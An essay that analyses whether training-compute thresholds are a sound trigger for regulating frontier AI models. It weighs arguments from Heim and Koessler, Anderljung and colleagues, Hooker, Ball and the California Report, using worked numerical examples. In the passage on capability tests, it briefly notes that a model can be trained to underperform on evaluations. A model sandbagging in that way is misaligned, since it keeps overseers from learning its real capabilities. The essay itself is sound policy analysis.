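Anderljung and colleagues assume that advanced models will continue to need large resources, but list this among their uncertainties. Belfield assumes that performance will keep improving reliably with compute, and accepts that the proposals would be "much less motivating" if it didn't.

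A sudden jump in capability as training compute increases directly supports the second premise, but a capability that nobody forecast supports it only if large models produce more or worse surprises than small ones. Ganguli and colleagues think they do, because larger models are harder to characterise and many of the most surprising abilities appear only at large scale.

Anderljung and colleagues also mention unexpected capability gains that don't require a larger training run. Users found that a model solves more problems when asked to think step by step, and a model does better on some tasks when it can use a calculator or a search engine. These gains make dangerous capabilities harder to forecast, which supports the first premise. But they weaken the second premise, because they let a smaller model do more than its training compute would suggest.

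Heim and Koessler have a partial answer. They expect such improvements to make models in general more capable without letting a small model overtake one trained with orders of magnitude more compute, and some of the techniques work better on larger models. If they are right, the largest models would still be the first to become dangerous, even though nobody could predict how capable a given model would become.

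Even if that is right, a capability that first appears above the threshold may later appear in models trained below it. *The Closing Window* (2026) states a stronger condition, that training thresholds are effective only if models trainable below them remain harmless. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and two years later better methods produce it with 5 × 10^25. The second premise would have been correct, but a 10^26 threshold would miss the later model.

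The argument is therefore stronger as a case for early warning than for lasting control. Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, hope that careful work on the most advanced models will give people time to develop safety practices and defences before the same capabilities spread. The article in Transformer covers how to notice dangerous capabilities when they first appear, but not how to deal with them in the long term.

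### From compute to risk

Heim and Koessler break the connection between training compute and risk into three links. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to increase its capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to increase risk. Scaling laws support only the first link.

The surprises occur in the second link, since a particular ability can jump while loss falls smoothly. The third link depends heavily on things outside the model, including how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society can cope with an attack or failure. Capable models may also do more damage when they fail, because more people use and rely on them.

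Each link weakens the connection. As an illustration, suppose that each had a correlation of 0.8, that the relationships were linear, and that each quantity affected the next one only. The correlation between compute and risk would then be

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Nobody has measured the real correlations in this way, but the example shows how three fairly strong links can add up to a weak one. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

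They favour it anyway because it has six features that suit a regulator:

- It tracks risk, at least roughly, through the three links.
- Developers can measure it easily and cheaply.
- It is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods will generally get a weaker model.
- Developers can estimate it before training and calculate it before release.
- Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can check it without seeing the model's design or training data.
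- It tracks cost, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

Only the first feature is evidence of danger. The difficulty of evasion depends on that feature, because cutting compute reduces the risk only if compute and capability are connected. The other four would make compute convenient to regulate even if it did not indicate risk.

Capability tests indicate danger more directly than training compute does, but small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results, and developers can choose favourable tests or train a model to underperform on them. Failing to find a capability also doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use both compute and capability tests, starting with compute.

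### What a filter can decide

They argue that cruder measures should trigger duties that are cheaper to meet and easier to reverse. Crossing a compute threshold would lead to notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. A government could require some precautions from the start, such as protection against theft, but should let a company drop any that prove unnecessary. They also point to this limited role in reply to the researcher Sara Hooker, who had questioned compute as a proxy for risk.

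They compare the filter to a rule in the EU's Digital Services Act. An online platform or search engine with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can be required to assess its systemic risks. The threshold identifies companies that have to look for problems, but reaching it doesn't show that a platform is harmful or determine by itself what the platform has to change. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency starts its ecological risk assessments by checking whether contaminants exceed a certain concentration, and goes further only if they do.

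The comparison shows that a simple number can be a reasonable starting point, but it makes compute look slightly better than it is. The number of users contributes directly to the harm a platform can do, because a dangerous feature reaches more people on a larger platform, while compute is connected to harm only through the three links. However, a developer can estimate compute before training, whereas a platform has no users to count until it launches.

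This early knowledge matters most for duties that have to start early. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to be able to tell, before they build a model, whether the rules will cover it. They also note that thieves could steal a model before its release. A model can also spread quickly. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access, and within a week people had posted its parameters on several websites.

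Timing is a weaker reason to use compute as the trigger for duties that begin at release, because developers could have test results by then. But someone still has to decide which models to test. The article in Transformer argues that testing every model would require thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk, at a cost that would ruin many start-ups.

If tests miss unknown dangers, as Al Ramiah and colleagues argue, then a law that uses compute to decide which models to test will miss them too. Their proposal avoids this problem by letting governments stop training runs above a compute limit. But a ban also gives up the benefits of every model it prevents, so the premise that scrutiny imposes little burden can't justify it. Justifying a ban would take a much stronger claim about how likely or severe the danger is.

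The problem is smaller for risks that the article in Transformer calls "anticipated", such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon. Regulators already know what to test for and are unsure only when models will gain the ability. For dangers nobody has thought of, scrutiny has to include open-ended searching before release and monitoring afterwards. Ganguli and colleagues asked for evaluations of this kind, which look for new capabilities instead of measuring known ones.

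*Beyond Training* (2026) still supports using compute thresholds as a filter. It calls them a useful "pre-screen" at the training stage but says they cannot govern what happens to a model afterwards.

### Why 10^26 and not 10^24?

Precaution alone doesn't determine where to put the threshold. If regulators should examine a model because it might be dangerous, the same reasoning could apply to a model trained with a hundredth of the compute. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes a 2025 proposal that does draw the line there, with an international ban on training above 10^24 FLOP.

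A simple calculation shows what else the argument needs. Examining a model is worthwhile if

p × r × H > c

where p is the chance that it has a serious danger nobody has found, H is the harm that would follow, r is the share of that harm the examination would prevent, and c is the cost of the examination. Suppose an examination costs $2 million and would prevent half the harm. For a harm of $1 billion, the examination pays if p is above 1 in 250. For a harm of $100 billion, it pays if p is above 1 in 25,000.

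The larger the feared harm, the lower the threshold should be. How much lower depends on how quickly p falls as compute falls, which Heim and Koessler stress is very uncertain.

The usual reply is that a lower threshold is too burdensome, because every extra model it covers takes up regulators' time and developers' money. According to Pistillo and colleagues, only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but over 200 had by the time they wrote. Even the present thresholds may soon cover many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

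Examining a model also adds proportionally more to the cost of a smaller training run. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a 10^26 run cost about $70 million, which implies about $700,000 for a 10^24 run. The same $2 million examination would add less than 3% to the cost of the larger run but cost nearly three times as much as the smaller one. Belfield expects compliance to be a small fraction of development costs, which is plausible only if the threshold is high or the duties for smaller models are much lighter.

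This is a good reason not to set the threshold very low, but it doesn't show that 10^26 is the right level. Heim and Koessler describe three options as of 2024. A threshold of 10^26 would cover only models beyond the existing frontier and could miss dangerous ones. A threshold of 10^25 would include models at the frontier. A threshold of 10^24 would be very cautious, with the largest margin of safety, but would burden many developers of harmless models. The best choice depends on how a government weighs missing dangerous models against burdening developers of harmless ones.

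A more specific argument for 10^26 is based on experience. When Anderljung and colleagues suggested the figure in 2023, it was probably more compute than anyone had used to train a model, so developers and users had experience only with models below it. Pistillo and colleagues likewise thought a lower threshold unwarranted because smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks. On this view, the threshold separates the scales people have tried from those they haven't, and it should rise as they try larger ones. The article in Transformer accordingly proposes testing the next generation of models and raising the threshold if nothing dangerous turns up.

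However, a new model may be harmful even if an older one trained with the same compute was harmless, because it could have better training data or a more efficient algorithm. Anderljung and colleagues recognised this, and suggested that a compute threshold could fall automatically as newer models' benchmark scores showed that developers were getting more from the same compute, much as some dollar amounts in American law rise with inflation. Because the formula would use the scores of existing models, a developer could still find out before training whether the law would cover its next model.

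## The argument that unpredictable capabilities make compute a poor trigger

Critics of compute thresholds often start from the same unexpected capability jumps that supporters cite. The fullest criticism is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Hooker called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Most of her reasons support one of two arguments, which require different evidence and have different answers.

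The placement argument is about where to draw the line:

1. Lawmakers can justify a particular threshold only if they have reason to think that risk rises at about that amount of compute.
2. To have such a reason, they would need to know which abilities appear at which scale.
3. Nobody can predict this reliably.

It follows that nobody can justify choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a much higher or lower number.

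The proxy argument is about whether compute is the right thing to measure:

1. Compute is a sensible trigger only if models trained with more of it are generally more dangerous.
2. Smaller models often overtake larger ones, because their developers have better data and methods.
3. Two models trained with the same compute can also differ greatly in risk, depending on their safeguards and on how people use them.

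It follows that a compute threshold will cover some models that need no scrutiny and miss others that do.

Only the placement argument depends on emergence, because it assumes that abilities jump as compute grows and that nobody can forecast the jumps. The proxy argument would hold even if every ability improved smoothly and predictably. A well-trained small model could still outdo a poorly trained large one, so a threshold could cover the wrong models. If more compute always produced a more dangerous model, compute would rank models perfectly by danger, but lawmakers still wouldn't know where to set the threshold if the dangerous abilities arrived in jumps nobody could foresee.

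### Choosing a number without a forecast

Hooker complained that lawmakers never explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26. Larger models do tend to produce more toxic text and memorize more rare details from their training data, which can leak private information. But researchers see these trends in models far below either threshold, so the trends can't explain why the thresholds are where they are. In 2024, Hooker found no deployed model that met the American threshold and only a handful that would meet the European one. Lawmakers were evidently worried about unforeseen risks from still larger models, and Hooker wanted to know what evidence they had about where those risks would begin.

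Scaling laws don't provide that evidence, because they predict a model's loss, not its performance on particular tasks. Hooker adds that researchers often fit their curves to fewer than 100 data points, because each one requires training a whole model, and that small errors build up the further ahead they forecast. A developer deciding how much data to use in its next run has to extrapolate only a short way, but a legislature wants precise answers about models several orders of magnitude larger, which is the kind of forecast researchers are worst at.

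Hooker concedes that some abilities are easier to predict. Performance at writing computer code followed a fairly predictable power law across ten orders of magnitude of compute, in which each tenfold increase in compute changed the score by about the same factor. This exception matters because cyberattacks, which require coding among other skills, are one of the harms that worry lawmakers. The third premise of the placement argument is therefore too strong, since forecasters can predict some abilities and not others. Hooker recommends that policymakers specify which risks and what range of compute they care about, which would make forecasts more accurate.

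The lower American threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, was an early test of whether lawmakers could choose a suitable number. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six, and many others came within a factor of ten. Hooker saw no sign that these models were decidedly riskier than earlier ones, and suggested that the threshold may have been too low. Developers could also avoid it easily by keeping biological sequences to just under half of the training data, since the model would then fall under the general threshold, which is a thousand times higher.

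Heim and Koessler respond directly to Hooker, accepting that the essay raises relevant challenges, but they think Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for. If crossing the threshold leads mainly to notification and testing, it only has to be low enough that models below it are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. It doesn't have to mark the point where danger starts. A regulator can get some evidence that the threshold is low enough by testing existing models, without forecasting what larger ones will do. The regulator can also leave a margin for error, and Heim and Koessler suggest about an order of magnitude to allow for better ways of improving models after pre-training.

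Using the threshold as an initial filter is a good answer to the placement argument, because it removes the need for a forecast that nobody can make. If the threshold is too low, some developers pay to test harmless models, but the filter keeps that cost small. It does nothing about a threshold that is too high, which Hooker calls "decorative", because nobody then has to test a dangerous model that falls below it. The answer therefore supports a cautious, lower threshold much better than a high one.

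The answer also assumes that if current models below the compute threshold are harmless, future ones will be too. The proxy argument gives reasons to doubt this assumption.

### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker's best-known evidence is a set of comparisons between open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, as did two other models with 27 and 35 billion. Aya 23 8B, from Hooker's own lab, has only 4.5% as many parameters as BLOOM 176B but easily outperformed it.

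Hooker also examined two years of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models by their test scores. Among models with up to 13 billion parameters, the average of the best daily scores rose from 38.59% to 77.15%. Over the same period, developers submitted more and more large models that scored below the best small one. Hooker attributes such gains to factors including cleaner training data, better fine-tuning, new architectures and distillation from stronger models.

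All of this is evidence from 2024 or earlier, and it has a flaw that matters for a law based on compute: Hooker sorted the models by parameters. Training compute also depends on the amount of data. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion, so the 6ND formula gives

Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

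Llama-3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B but only about five times as much training compute. BLOOM was 22 times the size of Llama-3 8B but had roughly half the training compute, because its developers used only about 366 billion tokens. A small model that beats a large one on the leaderboard may well have used more compute. Heim and Koessler consider parameter counts a worse guide to risk than compute, partly because a developer can remove many parameters after training without necessarily making the model less capable.

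Llama-3 8B did beat Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, but it also came out a year later, in 2024. The models in Hooker's other pair, BLOOM and Aya 23, came out two years apart. Both comparisons therefore mix differences in compute with a year or two of better methods, while Heim and Koessler claim only that compute tracks capability "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". The comparisons don't show that Meta could have trained an equally good model in 2024 with less compute and the same methods.

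This is a fair scientific reply to the proxy argument, but it is less useful to a legislator, because a fixed threshold compares models from different years, which Heim and Koessler's condition rules out. None of the models Hooker named had reached even the EU's threshold, so the examples show how a law could miss a dangerous model, but not that any law had done so.

Reversals can also occur between models of about the same age. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. If so, companies' methods can differ enough in a single year that ranking models by compute does not rank them by capability.

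Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. How much time they get depends on how fast it weakens. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) includes several estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves roughly threefold a year or a little more. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about two years, which is slower than a sudden jump but still fast for a legislature. The American and European thresholds differ by the same factor of ten. Small models may have gained less, since *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* describes experiments in which most of the improvement came from innovations that help more at larger scales.

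The other part of the proxy argument is that equally capable models can pose different risks. Hooker imagines two models trained with the same compute, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper that draws on Hooker's essay, contrasts compute with measures such as birth weight, which doctors use to decide which babies need extra care. Good evidence directly links birth weight to the harm doctors are trying to prevent.

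Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a very crude proxy. The filter is a reasonable answer here because a regulator can examine both of Hooker's models and then impose fewer requirements on the safer one. It doesn't help with a capable model that never reaches the threshold, because nobody has to examine that model.

### The incentive to use less compute

The policy writer Dean Ball made an economic version of the proxy argument in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024). American law regulates banks more strictly as they get bigger, which distorts their choices, but banks generally still want to grow. Compute, however, is a cost that AI companies would want to reduce even without regulation, and Ball argues that a threshold gives them one more reason to try to get the same results with less of it.

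Ball cited two recent examples. A year after the original GPT-4 came out, Cohere released an open model that outperformed it with, by Ball's estimate, about one-eighteenth as many parameters. Researchers at Sakana AI, a Japanese company, merged existing open models into a new one that scored better than any of them, using very little additional compute.

Heim and Koessler reply that a compute threshold is hard to evade unless a company finds a better method, which they regard as ordinary technical progress rather than a trick to escape the law.

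The threshold probably adds little to the existing incentive to use less compute. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for the computing in a 10^26 run implies that halving the compute would save $35 million. Avoiding a $2 million examination would be a minor bonus, except for a company whose planned run was only just over the threshold. But Ball's main point still holds. If a developer reaches a dangerous capability with less compute, the model escapes scrutiny whether or not the developer intended that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the steady fall in the compute needed the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

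Ball then argues that regulators face a dilemma. If they keep raising the threshold to match the largest models, it will cover only a few big companies, which already test their models, while smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities without crossing it. If they leave the threshold alone, it will eventually cover much of the industry. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* supports the second claim, forecasting that the number of models above a fixed threshold will grow faster each year.

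Heim and Koessler face the same dilemma, since they also see reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold. They would leave regulators to weigh those reasons against changes in the danger itself. For example, a society that has improved its cyber defences could tolerate more capable models.

Ball's proposal is milder than the post's title suggests. Ball would stop using compute to trigger regulation of models but would accept reporting requirements for the largest training runs. Reporting is also one of the main duties that Heim and Koessler want a threshold to trigger.

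### The SB 1047 veto and the California Report

The proxy argument soon reached California's governor. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It would have covered models that took 10^26 FLOP to train and cost at least $100 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

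In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". Here "emerge" means "appear". Newsom didn't claim that capabilities jump or that 10^26 was the wrong number, and he gave no example of a dangerous small model. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

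Heim and Koessler convincingly answer the point about settings. They think most AI rules should not depend on compute. A biased hiring tool can do harm at any size, so the law should regulate hiring tools directly, and a compute threshold can exist alongside such rules.

Heim and Koessler have less to say against the point about specialized models. Specialized biological tools generally need about one-hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters much more. A threshold low enough to catch them would cover a great many developers. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology, so they come close to agreeing with Newsom about what may be the most worrying kind of small model.

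Whether SB 1047 would have created a false sense of security depends partly on what it required. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Such a requirement is closer to Heim and Koessler's filter than the veto message implies, because each company would have decided which safeguards its policy contained. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which places a similar duty on large developers above the same compute threshold.

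Between the veto and SB 53, a group of academics and policy experts advised the state at Newsom's request. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, concluded that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter. They credited it with some of the same practical advantages as Heim and Koessler do, but listed these problems:

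- Models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of compute.
- Better algorithms may force lawmakers to update the number very often.
- Compute takes no account of how companies distribute a model or how widely people adopt it.
- Developers are shifting compute from training to the moment when a model answers a question.
- Distillation and synthetic data make the total hard to calculate.

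None of these problems involves a jump in capability. The first two make it harder to choose a threshold and keep it current, but they would do so even if every ability were perfectly predictable. By 2025, an official review could therefore make a substantial case, without mentioning emergence, against relying on compute alone.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting from a law's purpose. If the law aims to stop people from misusing a model's dangerous skill, the natural trigger is a test of that skill, although nobody can run the test before training. They also warned against generic measures of a company's size, noting that the Chinese company DeepSeek was small but had built highly influential models. SB 53 nevertheless includes a revenue threshold.

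Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, sorts the literature into three camps: researchers who favour well-designed compute thresholds, including Heim and Koessler; those who would avoid them as poor proxies, represented by Hooker; and those who would use compute only alongside closer measures of risk. Hooker's recommendations fit the third camp at least as well, because they would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically and allow compute to remain one of several measures in an index of risk.

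## Whether the two arguments contradict each other

The arguments for and against compute thresholds can both be right, because "unpredictable" has two meanings. Supporters mean that nobody knows how much training compute it will take to produce a dangerous capability. Critics sometimes mean the same thing and sometimes mean that training compute is a poor indicator of whether a model is dangerous. The table shows which sense of emergence each premise relies on.

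| Argument | Premise | Sense of emergence | What it assumes about compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| For thresholds | Dangerous capabilities may arrive without a forecast | Unforecast capability | Nothing |
| For thresholds | They will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute | Jump along compute, or a gradual rise | Capability grows with compute |
| Against: placement | Nobody can reliably predict which abilities appear at which scale | Jump along compute that is also unforecast | Each ability appears at some scale |
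| Against: proxy | Smaller models often overtake larger ones | Jump off compute, or gradual gains of the same kind | Compute ranks models badly |

Defenders of the placement argument can accept both of the supporters' premises, that capability grows with compute and that danger begins at some unknown point. They disagree with supporters only about whether a legislature may choose a number without knowing that point. The proxy argument, however, challenges the premise that danger will appear first in the largest models.

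### From "we do not know at what scale" to "scale does not tell us"

Speed limits illustrate the difference. Nobody can name the exact speed at which a road becomes dangerous, but a limit still makes sense because driving faster is reliably riskier, and that doesn't change from year to year. Hooker lists speed limits and blood-alcohol limits among the fixed thresholds that have worked. If some cars were safer at 150 km/h than others at 50, a speed limit would have a different problem, one that learning more about the exact danger speed would not solve.

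Hooker's essay makes both the placement argument and the proxy argument, and combines them in its conclusion that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing." But the two arguments need different evidence. An erratic benchmark curve supports the placement argument because it shows that an ability is hard to locate on the compute scale, while a small model that beats a large one supports the proxy argument because it shows that ranking those models by compute gives the wrong order.

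In *Beyond Training*'s summary, Hooker considers the relationship between compute and risk "neither stable nor monotonic". The relationship is monotonic if more compute never means less risk. It could be monotonic today and still be unstable, because the same risk might require less compute next year. Neither property depends on whether anyone can predict where danger begins.

Supporters can make a similar unsupported inference in the other direction. Anderljung and colleagues describe an inability to predict "what models" will have dangerous capabilities, and suggest very large training runs as an initial way to identify candidates. That suggestion follows from the unpredictability only if one also assumes that danger appears first at large scale.

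Some people have supported both ideas. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute to capability tests because of unknown risks, but they expect technical progress to make any fixed threshold outdated soon. Hooker is also listed as an author on Anderljung and colleagues' paper, although according to a note in it, being listed doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

### An illustration with an unknown danger level

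A small calculation can separate the two problems. Its numbers are invented. Suppose that a model is dangerous when

log10(training compute) + log10(algorithmic efficiency) ≥ θ

The base-10 logarithm of a number is its exponent when written as a power of ten, so 10^25 FLOP becomes 25. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method gets from a given amount of compute, relative to a baseline method with an efficiency of 1. θ (theta) stands for the danger level, which nobody knows.

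In Case 1, efficiency stays at 1, and θ is equally likely to lie anywhere from 25 to 28. A threshold at 10^25 covers every dangerous amount of compute, because danger can't begin below it. A threshold at 10^26 leaves a gap if θ is between 25 and 26, which is one third of the possible range, so the probability of a gap is 1/3.

In Case 2, better methods raise efficiency tenfold. This adds 1 to the left-hand side, so danger begins at a tenth of the compute, somewhere between 10^24 and 10^27. The probability of a gap rises to 1/3 for the lower threshold and 2/3 for the higher one. The last row of the table adds a further tenfold gain.

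| Algorithmic efficiency | Where danger may begin (FLOP) | Chance of a gap below 10^25 | Chance of a gap below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Case 1) | 10^25 to 10^28 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 (Case 2) | 10^24 to 10^27 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 100 | 10^23 to 10^26 | 2/3 | 1 |

These are the chances that a gap exists, not that somebody will train a dangerous model inside it.

Case 1 has the sharpest possible jump along compute. A model just below θ is harmless, a model just above it is dangerous, and nobody can predict where θ lies. A threshold at 10^25 still works. Unpredictable jumps are therefore compatible with a compute threshold, provided that the threshold is low enough.

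Setting a threshold "low enough" still requires some knowledge. The threshold works because the illustration assumes that θ is at least 25. If θ could be anything, no threshold would be safe. A real regulator would have to find a floor by testing existing models and leaving a margin for error, as Heim and Koessler suggest. So supporters can't claim complete ignorance about where danger begins, because they need to know roughly how much compute is safe.

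In Case 2, the threshold can fail without any surprise. It would fail in the same way if efficiency improved by a few percent a month and everybody could see it happening. It would also fail if danger grew gradually with compute instead of starting suddenly at θ, because after a tenfold gain in efficiency, each level of danger would take a tenth of the compute. Leaving the threshold fixed after such a gain has the same effect as raising it tenfold, so 10^25 does no better in Case 2 than 10^26 does in Case 1.

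A fixed threshold could still catch the first dangerous models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* distinguishes two effects of better methods and cheaper hardware. Under the "access effect", a given level of performance costs less to reach. Under the "performance effect", a given budget buys higher performance, so the biggest spenders' models also improve.

Suppose θ is 26.8, a leading developer trains with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a smaller one trains with 2 × 10^25. Their totals are 26.3 and 25.3, so neither model is dangerous. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, only the leader's model is dangerous, and a 10^26 threshold covers it. After another tenfold gain, the smaller developer's model is dangerous too, and the threshold does not cover it. The paper therefore concludes that overseeing the largest investors addresses the most severe risks "at least for a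 time". It adds that the leaders can end that period early by releasing their models' parameters, which lets others use the models without paying to train them.

### When developers differ in efficiency

So far, developers' methods have improved together, so compute still ranks models correctly at any one moment. A regulator that could measure the improvement could correct the threshold by lowering it. Differences between developers' methods cause a deeper problem.

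Suppose θ is 25.5 and everyone knows it. One developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP at an efficiency of 1, for a total of 25.3. Another uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP at an efficiency of 10, for a total of 25.7. A threshold at 10^25 FLOP covers the harmless model and misses the dangerous one. Any compute threshold low enough to cover the dangerous model would also cover the harmless one.

Better forecasts of the danger point, θ, would help in Case 1, where the ranking is perfect but θ is unknown. They would make no difference here, because θ is already known and the problem is an unreliable ranking. A regulator could still avoid missing dangerous models by setting a very low threshold, but the lower the threshold, the more harmless models it would cover.

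Compute ranks two models correctly as long as the larger run's advantage in compute is greater than the smaller run's advantage in efficiency. In the example, the larger run used four times as much compute, but the smaller run was ten times as efficient, so compute ranks them in the wrong order.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted an equation of much the same form to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The equation adds together the effects of compute, release period, developer and individual model on scores in the MMLU-Pro exam. Even after they adjusted for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as models at the 10th. That gap is wider than the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds, though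 some of it may reflect models specialised for this kind of exam.

In their results, compute mattered more at the top of the range, where it accounted for 80–90% of performance. Compute also varied far more than efficiency did, with models at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. Compute is therefore a good way to tell a giant model from a tiny one, but a much less reliable way to tell apart two models just on either side of a legal threshold.

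Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, likewise treats families of models as differing in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the formula, which for a single capability is roughly

capability ≈ slope × log(training compute) + offset

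The illustration above varies only the offset, but each family also has its own slope. If slopes differ, one family can be ahead of another at small scales and behind it at large ones, so no single figure will describe its efficiency. The full version also includes several capabilities, so a family could be efficient at one skill and not at another.

In the illustration, a regulator could correct the ranking by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. Heim and Koessler advise against this for now. Researchers haven't agreed which measure of performance should determine the factor, and developers can't reliably calculate it before training, although they can reliably calculate training compute in advance.

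### The warning that a sharp jump removes

A low threshold can still work when capabilities jump sharply, but the sharpness affects how much warning people get. In Case 1, suppose a regulator tests a model trained with 10^25.5 FLOP, about 3 × 10^25, and finds it harmless. The danger level must then lie between 10^25.5 and 10^28 FLOP. If the next training run is ten times as large, it reaches 10^26.5 FLOP. That covers one of the 2.5 remaining orders of magnitude, so the chance that it produces a dangerous model is 40%.

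Now suppose that the dangerous capability builds up gradually, and that tests can detect it at a tenth of the compute at which it becomes dangerous. If the same test at 10^25.5 finds no sign of it, the danger level must be above 10^26.5, so the next run is safe, at least while methods stay the same.

The strategy in the Transformer article is to test a new generation of models and raise the threshold if they turn out to be harmless. Its example is a threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and the compute expected for GPT-5. If training methods stay the same, raising the threshold to the compute used for the models already tested is safe even if capabilities jump, because larger models remain covered. But the first sign of danger may be a finished model that is already dangerous, and somebody could steal it before the tests are complete.

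Smaller steps reduce that risk. If the next run used only twice as much compute, the 40% chance would fall to about 12%. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that future safety standards might include avoiding large jumps in capability between generations of models.

Some jumps may be predictable. Ruan found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve and that researchers can predict them from smaller models. A steep rise in such abilities is less of a threat if someone measures the smaller models and fits the curve in time.

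### Can a threshold be low enough and still be useful?

A regulator can easily avoid missing dangerous models by covering nearly all models. In Case 1, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 removes the chance of a gap but increases the average range of harmless models covered from about 0.7 powers of ten to 1.5. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, the threshold would have to be 10^23 to guarantee no gap. The European Commission uses that level only to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Hooker also points to a severe shortage of government staff with AI expertise, so a regulator might not be able to examine every model covered by a low threshold.

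Whether the two arguments contradict each other depends on what the law requires once a model crosses the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes process rules, such as a requirement to register a model with the government, from substantive rules that would stop a company from deploying it in certain ways. It describes the downside of registration as practically negligible but says substantive rules need careful cost-benefit analysis. Heim and Koessler similarly think that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, other things being equal.

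A law could also use more than one threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a 2024 American proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, under which developers of models trained with less compute would register them in advance and run benchmarks. Developers of models trained with more compute would need a permit and a safety plan before training or deployment.

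The objection is therefore weak against a low threshold for registration but strong against one for permits or full audits. When duties are expensive, the threshold can't be very low, so not knowing where danger begins becomes a serious problem again. Supporters of heavy duties need better forecasts or a trigger other than compute, while supporters of light duties can accept all of the placement argument's claims about forecasting.

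### Does a threshold need a stated reason?

A critic could accept all of this and still object, as Hooker does, that a law should give a scientific reason for its threshold. Hooker cites the 1980 US Supreme Court case Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute in support. That case concerned a federal agency's limit on workers' exposure to benzene, not a number that a legislature wrote into a statute, so it doesn't show that compute thresholds are legally defective.

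The objection is fair as a demand for good lawmaking, and some common defences of thresholds don't meet it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, although it cites pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that can go wrong. Bommasani and colleagues say that useful thresholds must strike "pragmatic compromises" between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. These are reasons to use compute, but they would support 10^24 or 10^27 equally well. The same is true of Heim and Koessler's remark that regulators act because models might pose a high level of risk.

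A legislature can have a reason for choosing a particular number without knowing where danger begins. In Case 1, it could justify 10^25 by saying that danger can't begin below it and that the duties cost little. It could justify 10^26 by saying that it accepts a one-in-three chance of a gap in order to spare smaller developers. People could dispute either choice, but neither justification requires knowing θ. Hooker shows that lawmakers hadn't given such reasons, not that none were available.

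A good reason for setting a threshold can become outdated as training methods improve, so a legislature that relies on tests of existing models has to repeat them, including on models below the threshold.

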